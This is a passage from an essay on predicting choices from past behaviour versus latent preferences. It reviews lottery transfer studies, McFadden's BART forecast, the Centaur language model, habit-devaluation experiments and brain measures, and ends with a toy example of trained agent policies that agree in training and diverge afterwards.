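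The mentalist can answer that the forecaster still has to decide which properties to use. A slice of cake has countless properties, and she would be unlikely to list "second-largest" unless she knew something about guests and manners. On this view, she needs a hypothesis about the guest's psychology to predict which properties will matter when the menu changes.

In the 2013 version, Dietrich and List examined how far choices alone can show which properties an agent cares about. Roughly, they count a property as salient if adding it to an option or removing it changes what the agent chooses, when as little else as possible differs. Someone who takes a large blue T-shirt over a small red one may care about the size or the colour, so a forecaster needs to see choices between shirts that differ in only one of these. The contexts must also be alike, because a person who chooses moisturiser over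 sunscreen on a cloudy day may still care about UV protection on a sunny one. With enough varied baskets, this method recovers exactly what William and Pauline care about.

The method fails for a voter who supports experienced candidates in one election and young candidates in another, if every candidate so far has been either experienced or young but not both. Her votes fit the simple hypothesis that she cares about experience in the first election and youth in the second. But we can't tell from her votes whether she was seeking experience or avoiding youth, so the method counts both properties as salient in both elections. It then has to explain both elections with a single ranking, which is impossible because experienced candidates must rank above young ones to fit the first election and below them to fit the second.

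This matters to a forecaster when age and experience no longer go together. Dietrich and List suggest counting candidates as experienced if they have more than 20 years in politics and as young if they are under 50. Suppose that in another election like the first, a 45-year-old with 21 years in politics runs against a 60-year-old newcomer. The voter will support the 45-year-old if she was seeking experience, and the newcomer if she was avoiding youth. Her past votes fit both motives equally well, but she may be able to say which one she had.

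The mentalist is right that an agent's past choices may not determine which properties to use in predicting her choices in a new context. But a behaviourist can choose the properties without a psychological hypothesis, given data on what similar people did when the same thing changed, as in the example of the coffee drinker before her meeting.

In the model, a forecaster can make definite predictions about options the agent has never met if he describes them by properties they share with familiar ones. The theorem states what must be true of the agent for those predictions to be right. But this doesn't show that he needs a latent-preference model, because the simple rule that the guest takes the second-largest slice gives the same forecast for the second menu as the politeness hypothesis.

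The model also leaves open what preferences are. The two hypotheses about the yoghurts could be specified so that they predict the same choices for the woman in every case she would ever face. A mentalist could still say that at most one of them is true, depending on whether she notices the fruit on hot days, and could look for evidence in what she says or where she looks. A behaviourist would regard them as two descriptions of the same dispositions. If Clarke's argument that functionalist hypotheses reduce to claims about input and output is sound, a functionalist would find it hard to say how the two differ.

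## Prediction tests on human choices

In the cake example, a latent-preference model and a simple rule give the same forecast, so the example can't show which predicts better. Researchers have compared the two kinds of predictor by fitting a latent-preference model and a flexible algorithm to the same real choices, then testing both on choices left out of the fitting. Both use only choices and the circumstances in which people made them, so the comparison tests the form of the predictor. It can't show whether other evidence would help or what preferences are.

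### Putting a price on gambles

Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, using lotteries (gambles) with two possible prizes. For each lottery, participants reported a *certainty equivalent*, the sure amount of money they considered as good as the lottery. Someone indifferent between a sure $4 and a 50 per cent chance of $10 has a certainty equivalent of $4 for that lottery.

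The data came from 44 subject pools (groups of participants) in 14 earlier papers. One paper supplied 30 of the pools, each from a different country. The smallest pool had 72 reported values and the largest had 8,906. One pool used a single lottery, while another used 66.

Andrews and colleagues tested two latent-preference models. One was expected utility, with a single adjustable number for how quickly extra money loses its value. The other was cumulative prospect theory, a development of Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory. It gives a lottery that pays z₁ with probability p and z₂ otherwise the score

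w(p) × v(z₁) + (1 − w(p)) × v(z₂),

where z₁ is the larger prize in absolute size. The predicted certainty equivalent is the sure amount whose value v equals this score. The function v gives the value of money, with v(z) = z^α for gains and v(z) = −(−z)^β for losses. If α is 0.8 and β is 0.9, gaining $100 has a value of about 40 and losing $100 a value of about −63, so the loss matters more. The function w replaces each probability with a decision weight:

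w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ).

With δ = 1 and γ = 0.5, a probability of 10 per cent gets a weight of 25 per cent, and one of 90 per cent gets 75 per cent. If α is 1, the theory predicts that someone will value a 10 per cent chance of $100 at $25 and a 90 per cent chance at $75. Without the weighting, the values would be $10 and $90.

The flexible algorithms were a random forest and a kernel regression. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts lotteries into groups by yes-or-no questions, such as whether the larger prize is above $20, and uses the average certainty equivalent in a group as its prediction for each lottery in that group. Kernel regression predicts a lottery's certainty equivalent mainly from those of similar lotteries. Both algorithms map prizes and probabilities directly to a sum of money, without utilities or decision weights.

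In the first test, the researchers fitted each method to nine-tenths of a pool's data and predicted the remaining tenth, repeating this until they had predicted every tenth. Both flexible algorithms had smaller errors than both economic models in 38 of the 44 pools, but their lead was small. On average, the error was 1.06 times the random forest's for prospect theory and 1.21 times for expected utility.

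### From one group of people to another

Next, they fitted each method to one pool and used it to predict another. The 44 pools give 44 × 43 = 1,892 such pairs. Errors from different pairs are hard to compare, because people in some pools disagree more about what a lottery is worth, and no method can predict those pools well. The researchers therefore calculated a *normalised transfer error*. For a method fitted to pool A and tested on pool B, it is

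The ratio is the method's error on B after fitting to A, divided by the smallest error on B that any method achieves after fitting to B.

A score of 1 means the method did as well as the best method that had access to the data it was predicting, and a score of 2 means its error was twice as large.

| Method | 5th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 1.04 | 2.14 |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 1.02 | 2.62 |
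| Kernel regression | 1.02 | 5.33 |
| Random forest | 1.02 | 6.42 |

All four methods did about equally well in their best cases, but the flexible algorithms did much worse in their bad ones. The random forest was more accurate than prospect theory in about 35 per cent of the pairs, though seldom by much. In the worst pair, its error was almost 33 times that of prospect theory. Expected utility was the least accurate model within pools but had the lowest 95th-percentile error across them, so a forecaster who chose a method by its accuracy within one pool could easily have chosen one that predicted poorly in another.

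Andrews and colleagues also measured how much a forecaster would gain by refitting a method to the new pool. At the 95th percentile, expected utility's error was 1.30 times what it would have been after refitting, while the random forest's was 6.42 times. New data would therefore improve the forest's predictions much more.

If the pools are like random draws from all the pools that a forecaster might meet, the error for a new pool has at least an 81 per cent chance of falling between the two percentiles. That is a strong assumption, since 30 of the pools came from one paper. However, the flexible algorithms also transferred worse when the researchers treated each of the 14 papers as a single domain.

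### Why it matters which lotteries people saw

The flexible algorithms probably did not do badly only because they learned the quirks of one group of people and wrongly applied them to another. If that were the only reason, they should do badly whenever the people change. Andrews and colleagues repeated the analysis on just the 30 pools from a single paper, in which participants in 29 countries valued the same 27 lotteries and those in the remaining country valued 23 of them. The ranges of raw transfer error were indistinguishable across the methods. The normalised ranges still differed somewhat, but prospect theory and the random forest were closer together than before.

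When both pools contain the same lotteries, a method can reuse the first group's responses to each one. If the second group values the lotteries differently, every method makes much the same mistake. When the pools contain different lotteries, the method must also predict responses to lotteries missing from its data.

In the paper's simplified example, people in one pool value a 50 per cent chance of $10 at $3, and the researchers fit expected utility and a decision tree to this single fact. People in a second pool value the same lottery at $4. Both methods predict $3, a dollar too low. People in a third pool put a value of $11 on a different lottery, which pays $20 with a probability of 10 per cent and $10 otherwise. The tree again predicts $3, although this lottery never pays less than $10. Expected utility predicts just under $11.

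The researchers could predict much of the variation in the ratio of the random forest's error to prospect theory's from the lotteries in both pools, without using any information about how people valued them. The best single predictor was whether the larger prize varied in the data used for fitting. In three pools it did not, because every lottery had the same two prizes and only the probabilities changed. After fitting to one of these pools, the forest's error averaged about 5.5 times prospect theory's, compared with 1.4 times after fitting to any other pool. Fitting to three pools at once made the forest's errors much less variable, though the economic models still transferred better.

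This is good evidence that assumptions connecting one lottery to another help with prediction, but weaker evidence that those assumptions have to be about preferences. A random forest averages the certainty equivalents in its data, so it can't predict a value above the largest of them, even for a lottery with far bigger prizes. An economist could remove that limit by having the forest predict where the certainty equivalent lies between the two prizes. The forest would then never predict $3 for the third pool's lottery, and it would still not use utilities.

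Prospect theory is also fairly flexible. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, describes a measure of how much a model rules out. A model that scores 0 can fit any pattern of answers, and one that scores 1 fits randomly generated patterns no better than a simple baseline. For lotteries with two prizes, a standard version of prospect theory scores only 0.28. Its good fit within a pool could therefore come from flexibility, so its success across pools is better evidence that it has captured something general.

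Forecasters can also combine the two forms. Liang reports that Peterson and colleagues (2021) kept the structure of prospect theory but used neural networks to learn the value and weighting functions from people's choices between lotteries. This hybrid predicted new choices slightly better than a similar hybrid without probability weighting, and better than prospect theory with the usual formulas for the weights.

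In another study that Liang describes, she and Fudenberg used a flexible algorithm to find out what a latent-preference model was missing. The algorithm predicted people's first moves in simple games better than the leading theories. They looked at the games where the algorithm was right and a simple theory of play was wrong, and noticed that the players seemed to avoid risk. Once they added risk aversion to the theory, it matched the algorithm and continued to predict well in new games.

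### A railway that had not opened

In the early 1970s the economist Daniel McFadden tried to predict how many people would use Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), an electric railway under construction in and around San Francisco. Unlike lotteries with new prizes, which are still a familiar kind of option, BART was a form of transport that didn't yet exist in the area. McFadden recounts in Access Magazine (2002) that his team surveyed travellers in 1972, ran a larger survey in 1973 and interviewed the same people again in 1975, when the trains were running.

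He used a *multinomial logit* model, which gives each way of travelling a score V based on characteristics such as journey time and cost. The model adds a random term for everything the researcher can't observe and assumes that each traveller takes the option with the highest total. For a standard choice of random term, the share of travellers who choose option i is

e^(Vᵢ) / Σ e^(Vⱼ),

where the sum covers all the available options. If driving scores 2 and the bus scores 1, about 73 per cent of people drive and 27 per cent take the bus. A new train with a score of 0 would attract 9 per cent. As in Lancaster's theory of consumer demand, people choose by characteristics, so the forecaster can score the train before anyone has ridden on it.

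McFadden's forecast for journeys to work can be compared with what people did after BART opened:

| Way of travelling to work | Predicted share | Actual share | Forecast too high (+) or too low (−), in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% | +0.1 |
| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% | +2.7 |
| Carpool | 22.9% | 21.7% | +1.2 |
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% | −4.1 |

The official forecast in 1973 was that BART would carry about 15 per cent of work trips. According to another article in Access Magazine, written thirty years after the railway opened, BART had initially forecast that it would have 258,500 riders in 1975, about twice the actual 131,400.

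McFadden's success with BART probably involved some luck, because his forecasts for the other three ways of travelling missed by 1.2 to 4.1 percentage points. The official forecast was also a weak benchmark. McFadden says it was based very loosely on a gravity model, which predicts travel between areas from their size and the distance between them, and partly on enthusiasm for the project. The comparison shows that a latent-preference model can forecast demand for a new option, but not that a flexible algorithm fitted to the same journey times and costs would have failed.

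The logit formula also rests on the questionable assumption that a new option takes the same proportion of users from each existing option. In the example with the train, driving and the bus each lose 9 per cent of their users. If a second bus company, identical to the first, opened instead, the formula would predict that the share of people who drive would fall from 73 to 58 per cent, although drivers would have no new reason to take a bus. McFadden's model predicted too many bus passengers and too few people driving alone, as we would expect if BART drew more heavily on bus passengers than the formula predicted. Other errors could have produced the same pattern.

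### Paying families to send their children to school

Forecasters face a similar problem when a government changes the consequences of a familiar choice. Under a conditional cash transfer, a family receives money if its child goes to school. *Evaluating Ex Ante Counterfactual Predictions Using Ex Post Causal Inference* (Gechter, Samii and colleagues, 2018) compares forecasts for such programmes. Liang cites it as evidence that structural models, which describe how people make decisions, lead to better policy recommendations in new places than black-box methods do, but the results in its July 2019 version are more mixed.

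Gechter and colleagues imagined an official in Morocco who has to decide which children should be eligible for payments. The official has the results of an experiment with payments in Mexico, and data on Moroccan families who received no payments. The researchers used four methods to produce recommendations from this information, then judged those recommendations by the results of an actual experiment in Morocco.

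Two of the methods extrapolated from Mexico to Morocco. The simpler one used the average effect of the payments on Mexican children of each age and sex as the prediction for Moroccan children of the same age and sex. The other used a random forest to estimate effects from many more characteristics of the children and their families.

The other two methods were structural models of a family's choice between school and work. A forecaster can use the simpler one to predict the response to a payment that no family in the data has received. Suppose a family has an income of 100 without the child's earnings, the child could earn 30, and the government offers 10 for attending school. The family will have 110 if the child goes to school and 130 if the child works. A family with an income of 110 and a child who could earn 20 faces the same choice without any payment. If families care only about their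 total income and whether the child is at school, the forecaster can predict the first family's choice from the choices of families like the second. In the more complex model, families also look ahead to later years of schooling.

Gechter and colleagues scored each recommendation by how much it would raise school enrolment, minus an allowance for the cost of the payments. The last column below compares each score with the score of the simple extrapolation by age and sex.

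| Method | Children recommended for payments | Difference in score, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation by age and sex | 13% | – |
| Structural model with planning ahead | 0.1% | −0.4 |
| Random forest | 38% | −1.8 |
| Simple structural model | 45% | −4.6 |
| Paying for every child | 100% | −6.5 |

The 0.4-point difference is too small to distinguish from chance, so one structural model tied for first among the four methods. The other, simpler structural model came last. The researchers suspect that the random forest picked up peculiarities of the Mexican programme. They attribute the simpler structural model's errors to its flexible component, which estimated how enrolment varies with income and wages and tended to exaggerate the effect of the payments. Too much flexibility may therefore have harmed a model of latent preferences as well as the random forest, which doesn't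 model preferences. The extrapolation by age and sex doesn't model them either, but it predicted well.

This test also did not isolate the effect of form, because the two extrapolations used data on how Mexican families responded to payments, while the structural models used data on Moroccan families who had not been offered any. The two methods that tied for first place led to very different recommendations. They scored about the same because the payments were barely worth their cost for any group of children, so the tie is little evidence of accuracy. Gechter and colleagues call the results preliminary, and the results cover only one pair of countries.

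### A language model trained on people's choices

The random forest in the lottery study did better with data from more pools. This suggests that a flexible predictor might cope with new situations if its training data were varied enough. Marcel Binz and colleagues tried this on a much larger scale with Centaur, a language model they introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025).

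Researchers built Centaur by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B, a language model made by Meta, to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. The training dataset, Psych-101, covers 160 experiments and contains more than 10 million choices by more than 60,000 people. The researchers rewrote each experiment as text, including the participants' choices trial by trial. For a new participant, Centaur takes in a description of the task and what the person has done so far, and gives a probability for each possible next choice. The researchers did not build a utility function or a set of beliefs into it.

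Binz and colleagues first tested Centaur on participants they had left out of the training data. It predicted their choices better than existing cognitive models did, including models designed for those tasks. The training data included other participants from the same experiments, so this test resembles predicting within a pool.

The other three tests changed the situation. One gave a familiar task a new cover story, in which participants chose between magic carpets instead of spaceships. Another added a third option to a task that had only two in the training data. The last used logical reasoning problems, a kind of task missing from Psych-101. The researchers report that Centaur's predictions generalized to all three. Neither prospect theory nor McFadden's model could predict answers to a logic problem without much additional theory.

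Centaur is therefore a serious counterexample to the idea that only a model with explicit preferences can predict choices beyond its data. But its success doesn't show that a flat mapping fitted to choices alone would predict as well, because Llama had already been trained, before the fine-tuning, on a vast amount of text in which people describe what they want, what they believe and why they act. The random forest in the lottery study had no such training. Training may also have produced something inside Centaur that works like a model of beliefs and preferences, and accurate predictions can't rule this out.

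In 2025, the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues objected that Centaur could recall much longer strings of digits than people can. A model of human behaviour should predict that people will forget most of a very long string, even if the computer running the model can store every digit.

In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) replaced a task's usual instructions with an order to give one particular answer. Centaur often continued to give the answers that suited the original task, whereas people would presumably have followed the new instructions. This suggests that some of Centaur's accuracy comes from patterns in the experiments' answers that don't depend on what participants were asked to do. Such patterns help predict another participant's answers in the same experiment, but they lead to wrong predictions when new instructions give people a reason to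 choose differently.

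## Internal measurements in animals and people

Liu and Ding's new instructions gave people a reason to change their answers, much as a rat has a reason to stop pressing a lever if the food it earns has become disgusting. Since the early 1980s, psychologists have used this kind of change to test how well an animal's past actions predict its next ones. Their experiments, and later ones on people, bear on whether a forecaster should collect anything besides choices, such as brain scans, ratings or stated intentions.

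### Rats and devalued food

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and gave them another type whether they pressed or not. They then gave some of the rats an aversion to the food they had worked for and the others an aversion to the free food. Researchers usually create such an aversion by letting a rat eat the food and then making it ill with an injection of lithium chloride. When the rats returned to the lever, those with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than the others.

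The experiment included free food because illness might make any rat less active. Both groups had acquired an aversion, so a general effect of illness can't explain the difference. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

The lever produced no food during the test, a procedure psychologists call *extinction*. If it had, the rats could have learned by pressing that the lever now led to something nasty. Without food, they had to combine two things they had learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is nasty. The whole procedure, *outcome devaluation*, is the standard test of whether an action depends on the current value of its outcome. Psychologists call the action *goal-directed* if it does, and a *habit* if the situation triggers it regardless of that value.

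Long training can turn a goal-directed action into a habit. In 1982 Adams compared rats trained with 100 rewarded lever presses and rats trained with 500. After 100 presses, rats pressed less if their food had become unpleasant. After 500, they pressed just as much as rats whose food was still good.

Two simple learning rules show how animals that have pressed equally often can differ in this test. A *model-free* learner keeps a single score, Q, for pressing and adjusts it after each press:

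Q ← Q + α(r − Q),

where r is the reward it has just received and α sets the speed of learning. A *model-based* learner works out the value of pressing from what it expects to follow:

value of pressing = P(food | press) × v(food),

where P(food | press) is the probability that a press brings food and v(food) is what the food is worth to it now. If every press brings food worth 1, both learners end up valuing pressing at about 1, and we can suppose that they press equally often.

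Now the food becomes nauseating and v falls to −1. The model-based learner's value for pressing drops to −1 before it presses the lever again. The model-free learner's Q stays at 1 until it presses again. With α at 0.1, Q falls to 0.9 after one unrewarded press and 0.81 after two, as it would if the food were still good.

A forecaster who had only seen the two rats press for food before it was devalued could not tell which rule each one followed. The observer of Anna and Ben, who carried umbrellas on the same mornings for different reasons, had the same problem. The devaluation test doesn't measure anything inside the rat. It shows the difference only through how the rats press after the food is devalued, which is the behaviour the forecaster wanted to predict. If he had watched only the last training session, he could improve his forecast by finding out how long the rat had trained, but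 that is still evidence about past behaviour.

Length of training is an unreliable guide to whether an action has become a habit, though. Rats that can choose between two responses during training remain goal-directed even after long training. Garr and Delamater found in 2019 that rats performing a sequence of different actions for food were still goal-directed after 60 days. The reward schedule also matters. Rats are less sensitive to devaluation when food becomes available after a period of time than when it depends on the number of presses. Lesion studies suggest that separate brain systems support habits and goal-directed actions in rats. Researchers could in principle use a brain measurement to tell which system controls a rat's pressing before they devalue the food.

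### The search for habits in people

In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues reported a similar effect of long training in people. Their 31 participants pressed keys for M&Ms or Fritos, while abstract images on a screen showed which snack was available. After training, they ate one of the snacks until they wanted no more of it. Participants who had trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, but those who had trained for three days did not.

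This was still the only such demonstration in 2018, when de Wit, Kindt and colleagues described five attempts of their own in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*. In two, people pressed foot pedals to avoid a shock or a loud noise, and the researchers then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist or removed the earpiece from one ear. In a third, people pressed keys to win coins, some of which later lost their value in a "stock market crash". The other two repeated the snack experiment in New York and Amsterdam.

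| Task | People | Training compared | Bayes factor against an effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a shock | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal | 1.77 |
| Avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | 0.71 |
| Win coins | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per picture | 4.04 |
| Earn snacks (New York) | 64 | 1 or 3 days | 3.96 |
| Earn snacks (Amsterdam) | 51 | 1 or 3 days | 3.71 |

A Bayes factor of 4 here means that the results were four times as probable if extra training made no difference to how people responded to devaluation as if it did. A value below 1 favours a difference, but 0.71 is only weak evidence for one. In that experiment, the group with the most training adjusted no worse than the group with the least.

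Most people responded to the change. In the shock experiment, the share of trials on which they pressed fell by 74 percentage points for the disconnected wrist and by 2 for the other. In New York, one group averaged 1,897 presses in one day and another averaged 8,642 in three days. Both groups cut back on the snack they had eaten their fill of.

De Wit and colleagues considered several possible reasons why their results differed from the 2009 results. The original participants had lain in a noisy and perhaps stressful brain scanner, which might have strengthened their habits. They were also told only on the first day that they didn't have to keep pressing for food they no longer wanted, so the one-day group took the test the day they heard this and the three-day group took it two days later. In New York and Amsterdam, the experimenters repeated the instruction every day.

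*The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) describes two further attempts to repeat the experiment, one by Pool and colleagues at several sites and one by Gera and colleagues inside a scanner. Neither found an effect of longer training, so the scanner is probably not the explanation. Two other studies used different tasks. *Enhanced Avoidance Habits in Relation to History of Early-Life Stress* (2019) reports that five times as much training, all in one session, did not make avoidance more habitual. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025) reports the same outcome after three days of training, using a test that weakens the link between an action and its reward instead of spoiling the reward.

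Three days may be too short to form a habit. De Wit and colleagues mention a diary study in which people took an average of 66 days to form a new everyday habit (range 18 to 254). Longer training has made people less flexible in some experiments. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) describes a phone game in which people who trained for longer were less sensitive to devaluation. The keenest players had more training and more rewards than the others, yet were more likely to remain goal-directed. A forecaster who looked only at how often each player had acted would have expected these players to be less goal-directed than the others.

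Habits also show more clearly when people respond fast. In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025), long training reduced flexibility when people responded in about half a second to a second, but the effect had largely gone at 2.5 to 3 seconds. The researchers had to exclude about half the participants in one version and 30 per cent in another, so it is harder to say how common the effect is. Time pressure did not reveal habits in Amsterdam, where an extra test showed each image for only 0.8 seconds. People pressed about 22 times out of 27 for the snack they wanted and fewer than 3 times for the other, however long they had trained. A forecaster can take the time available for a response into account without measuring anything internal, because it is part of the choice context.

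### People who still wanted the food

Pool, Gera and their colleagues also looked for groups of participants who responded to devaluation in similar ways. Most people in both training conditions had not adjusted their pressing. The researchers concluded that a single day of the task is enough to create habits, so more training can add little.

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues think many of these people still wanted the food. Participants knew nobody would make them eat what they won. Some may have wanted it for later or thought they were supposed to win as much as possible, and others may have pressed because they were bored. If so, they were acting for a goal, and the experimenters mistook this for habit.

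To test the idea, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced food with money. After training, one of the outcomes became a loss of money, so participants had no reason to save it for later. Of the 123 students who completed the experiment, 107 passed a check that they had learned which image went with which outcome. Training for three days instead of one again made no difference.

Before the experiment, the researchers had predicted a single, goal-directed group. They found two groups, but most participants now adjusted their pressing. Those who didn't were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions about the change in value. When the researchers reanalysed the data from Pool, Gera and their colleagues, persistence also depended on how well the devaluation had worked.

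Data from the snack experiments are good evidence that a simple rating can add to what a forecaster learns from a record of presses. Participants rated how pleasant they found each food before and after eating their fill of one. The average rating of that food fell, which the researchers took as confirmation that the devaluation had worked, but an average can hide people whose ratings barely changed. In Gera and colleagues' data, the people whose ratings of the food fell least were also more likely to keep pressing for it. Their ratings were available before the test, when their presses gave no sign of who would stop. However, these are correlations in data the researchers already had, and they don't show how accurately ratings would identify persistent people in a new group.

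Other self-reports were less useful. Pool, Gera and colleagues found that people who reported more stress were more likely to persist, but Vázquez-Millán and colleagues couldn't reproduce this. In Amsterdam, participants with three days of training agreed more strongly that they had pressed "without having to consciously remember to". But they stopped pressing for the unwanted snack as readily as everyone else, so a forecaster who took their answer as a sign of inflexible habit would have been wrong.

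Some brain measurements vary with how well people adjust. De Wit and colleagues cite a study that used scans to estimate the strength of connections between brain regions. People with stronger connections between the caudate and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex were better at withholding a response when its outcome had lost its value, while those with stronger connections between the posterior putamen and the premotor cortex were worse at it. In the 2009 snack experiment, activity in the posterior putamen increased with practice, but it isn't clear whether the increase was related to how people responded when they had eaten enough.

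Choices in another task may provide similar information without a scanner. Two studies that de Wit and colleagues discuss used people's choices in a two-step decision game to estimate how much they relied on model-based and model-free learning. People who relied more on model-based learning also adjusted better to devaluation, while the model-free estimate was unrelated to adjustment. In an exploratory analysis, however, the phone-game researchers found that model-free learning was associated with goal-directed behaviour, while model-based learning was associated with neither goal-directed nor habitual behaviour. A forecaster would therefore need to check the relationship in the task he cares about before relying on it.

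### Past behaviour and stated intentions

In everyday life, the easiest alternative to using a record of someone's behaviour is to ask what she intends to do. The psychologists Judith Ouellette and Wendy Wood compared the two in a 1998 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies. They concluded that past behaviour is the better predictor for well-practised actions in a stable context, and intentions are better when an action is less familiar or its context keeps changing.

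Suppose a woman has driven to work every day for three years and says she will start cycling on Monday. If her home, hours and parking space stay the same, a forecaster should hesitate to predict that she will cycle. If she is also moving house that weekend, the forecaster should take her intention more seriously, because much of what prompted her to drive will be gone.

Past behaviour can predict future behaviour well even without habit. The woman in the canteen may order curry next month because she still likes it, in which case her past orders would be a good guide as long as the curry stayed the same. To separate habit from lasting preference, an experimenter would have to make the curry worse, as Adams and Dickinson did with the rats' food, and see whether she still orders it.

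De Wit and colleagues describe a field experiment in which researchers gave people stale popcorn in either a cinema or a meeting room. People who reported a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema tended to eat more of it there, but habit strength did not predict how much people ate in the meeting room. People's reports of their habits could therefore help predict who would keep eating bad popcorn, but only in the place where they had formed the habit. De Wit and colleagues caution that people can describe their own habits only up to a point.

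Habit and intention may also matter to different degrees on different days. *An app with brief behavioural support to promote physical activity*, a plan for a trial with cancer patients, cites evidence that habits predict behaviour particularly on days when people's intentions are weaker than usual. If someone who usually runs before breakfast wakes up keen to run, her habit and her intention both predict that she will. Her habit is more useful for predicting what she'll do on a morning when she doesn't feel like running.

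People can sometimes override a learned response by making a specific plan, such as "if I see the biscuits, I will make tea". In *Demonstrating and disrupting well-learned habits* (2020), Webb and colleagues trained people for five days to detect a target. These plans disrupted the response learned in the laboratory but did not break smoking habits. A smoker's plan to stop is therefore weaker evidence of what she will do than a plan to change something she started doing last week.

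### Predicting choices from brain activity and ratings

A forecaster may have no relevant record, as when the canteen adds ramen. *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices* (Smith, Bernheim, Camerer and Rangel, 2014) tried to predict choices in this kind of situation from brain recordings. The researchers recorded people's neural responses to items while those people were not making decisions, then fitted models that related the responses to choices. They used the models to predict choices left out of the fitting, some involving new items and others made by new groups of people.

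In the canteen example, the co-worker would need recordings of the woman's brain activity as she looked at pictures of curry, pasta and soup, and a record of which she chose. He could then show her a picture of ramen and predict her choice from her brain's response. Predicting new people's choices resembles Clarke's invented example of soft drinks and skin responses, except that Smith and colleagues had real recordings.

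Smith and colleagues judged their predictions accurate enough to show that the method is feasible. They proposed it for cases where choice data are unavailable or too limited for standard methods, so they were not claiming that a scan predicts choices better than a good record of past choices. To be worthwhile, a scan has to improve on predicting the most popular option for everyone, as well as on a coin toss. If most people prefer curry to soup, for example, predicting curry every time already beats a coin toss. Noise in the recordings makes it harder to improve on that prediction.

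The timing of the measurement also matters. If the forecaster records the woman's response to a picture of curry on Monday, and on Tuesday she hears that the cook has reheated the curry, the recording is as out of date as a record of what she ate for lunch on Monday. He can take another recording after she hears the news, or look for a measure that separates her tastes from her beliefs. The snack ratings had an advantage because participants gave them after eating their fill, so the ratings reflected a change that had not yet shown up in anyone's pressing.

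Ratings can also help predict how people will respond to new conditions, such as a price change. In a 2013 working paper, Bernheim and another group of co-authors looked at how people's ratings of options relate to how often they choose them, and used that relationship to predict choices. Suppose a shop has always sold a mug for £5 and wants to forecast sales at £7. Among its other goods, items rated 6 out of 10 on average at their current prices each sell to 40 per cent of customers, and items rated 5 each sell to 30 per cent. If customers' average rating of the mug is 6 at £5 and 5 at £7, the shop can expect to lose a quarter of its mug sales by raising the price.

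The mug's sales record could not support this forecast because the price has never changed. Even where prices have changed, a sales record can mislead if the shop raised them when demand was high. In a laboratory experiment, Bernheim and his co-authors found that ratings gave accurate estimates of how purchases respond to price where standard methods were very inaccurate or could not give an estimate. The method assumes that ratings relate to purchases in the same way for the mug at £7 as for the goods already on sale. This assumption could fail if, for instance, customers give low ratings in the hope of keeping the price down.

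### Do choices still have the last word?

A behaviourist can reply, as Gul and Pesendorfer could about the skin responses, that we can interpret all these measures only by relating them to choices. Smith and colleagues needed choices to interpret the neural responses, and the shop needs sales figures to interpret a rating of 6.

This reply is right about how researchers validate the measures, but the measures aren't redundant. Doctors learned what high cholesterol means by seeing which patients later had heart attacks, and the test is still useful for a patient who has never had one. Similarly, researchers validate a brain measurement or a rating against choices made by other people, about other items or on earlier occasions, not against the choice that the forecaster wants to predict.

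A more serious problem is that the relationship between a measure and choice may not hold in the new situation. A model that predicts choices among snacks from neural responses may work for another snack, but there is less reason to trust it for job offers. So a forecaster with internal measurements still has to extrapolate, by assuming that ratings or neural responses will relate to choices as they did before, rather than that the old choices will continue. This can be the safer assumption. The woman has no record of choosing or refusing ramen, but her response to it may well relate to her choice as her response to curry did.

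Habit measures are harder to validate because researchers define a habit by the behaviour they want to predict. De Wit and colleagues point out that someone who keeps responding for a worthless outcome may have a strong habit, weak goal-directed control, or both. These possibilities could lead to different predictions about what she will do when the situation changes again. We expect a person with a strong habit to do better once the familiar cue is gone, whereas someone with weak control might do badly wherever she has to work out the consequences of her actions.

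Researchers gave people with obsessive-compulsive disorder the devaluation task with pictures and points. Those who adjusted worst tended to know less about which response led to which outcome, but their failure to adjust was unrelated to how well they knew which response went with which picture. A later brain-imaging study found unusual activity in the caudate, which researchers associate with goal-directed control, and no difference in the putamen, which they associate with habit. Both findings suggest weak goal-directed control more than strong habits, although the patients' failure to adjust could have come from either. Researchers would still have to observe the patients' choices in other situations to learn whether measuring goal-directed control improves forecasts.

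Evidence other than choices can also correct how researchers interpret choices. Pressing for a snack after eating one's fill of it looked like a habit until the ratings suggested that some people still found the snack pleasant. A behaviourist could have tested this by offering participants another choice, such as whether to take a bag of the snack home. But she would have had to think of that explanation first and run an extra test, whereas the experimenters already had each participant's rating.

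## Learned policies that agree in training and differ afterwards

Someone who keeps pressing a button for a snack may do so from habit or because she still wants the snack, and her earlier presses don't show which. Engineers face the same ambiguity with software agents they have trained themselves. Such an agent follows a *policy*, a rule that maps its observations to an action or to a probability for each action. The rule is usually a neural network.

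In *reinforcement learning*, engineers write a *reward function*, which gives a number to each thing that can happen, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's policy to collect more reward. Two policies that act alike on every training input earn the same reward, even if they would act differently on other inputs. The reward therefore favours neither, and which one training produces depends on the design of the network, the algorithm and chance.

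### A corridor with five cells

A corridor has five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. An agent can step left or right, and it earns a reward of 1 for reaching a coin. In training, the coin is always in cell 5, and the agent starts in one of the other four cells. A policy of going to the coin and a policy of always going right both step right from each of those four cells, so both get perfect scores.

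The engineers then move the coin to cell 1 and start the agent in cell 3. Under one policy, the agent steps left twice and collects the coin, while under the other it goes to the right-hand wall and stays there. Other policies also fit the training record, in the same way that many dispositions fitted the record of the woman choosing between coffee and tea.

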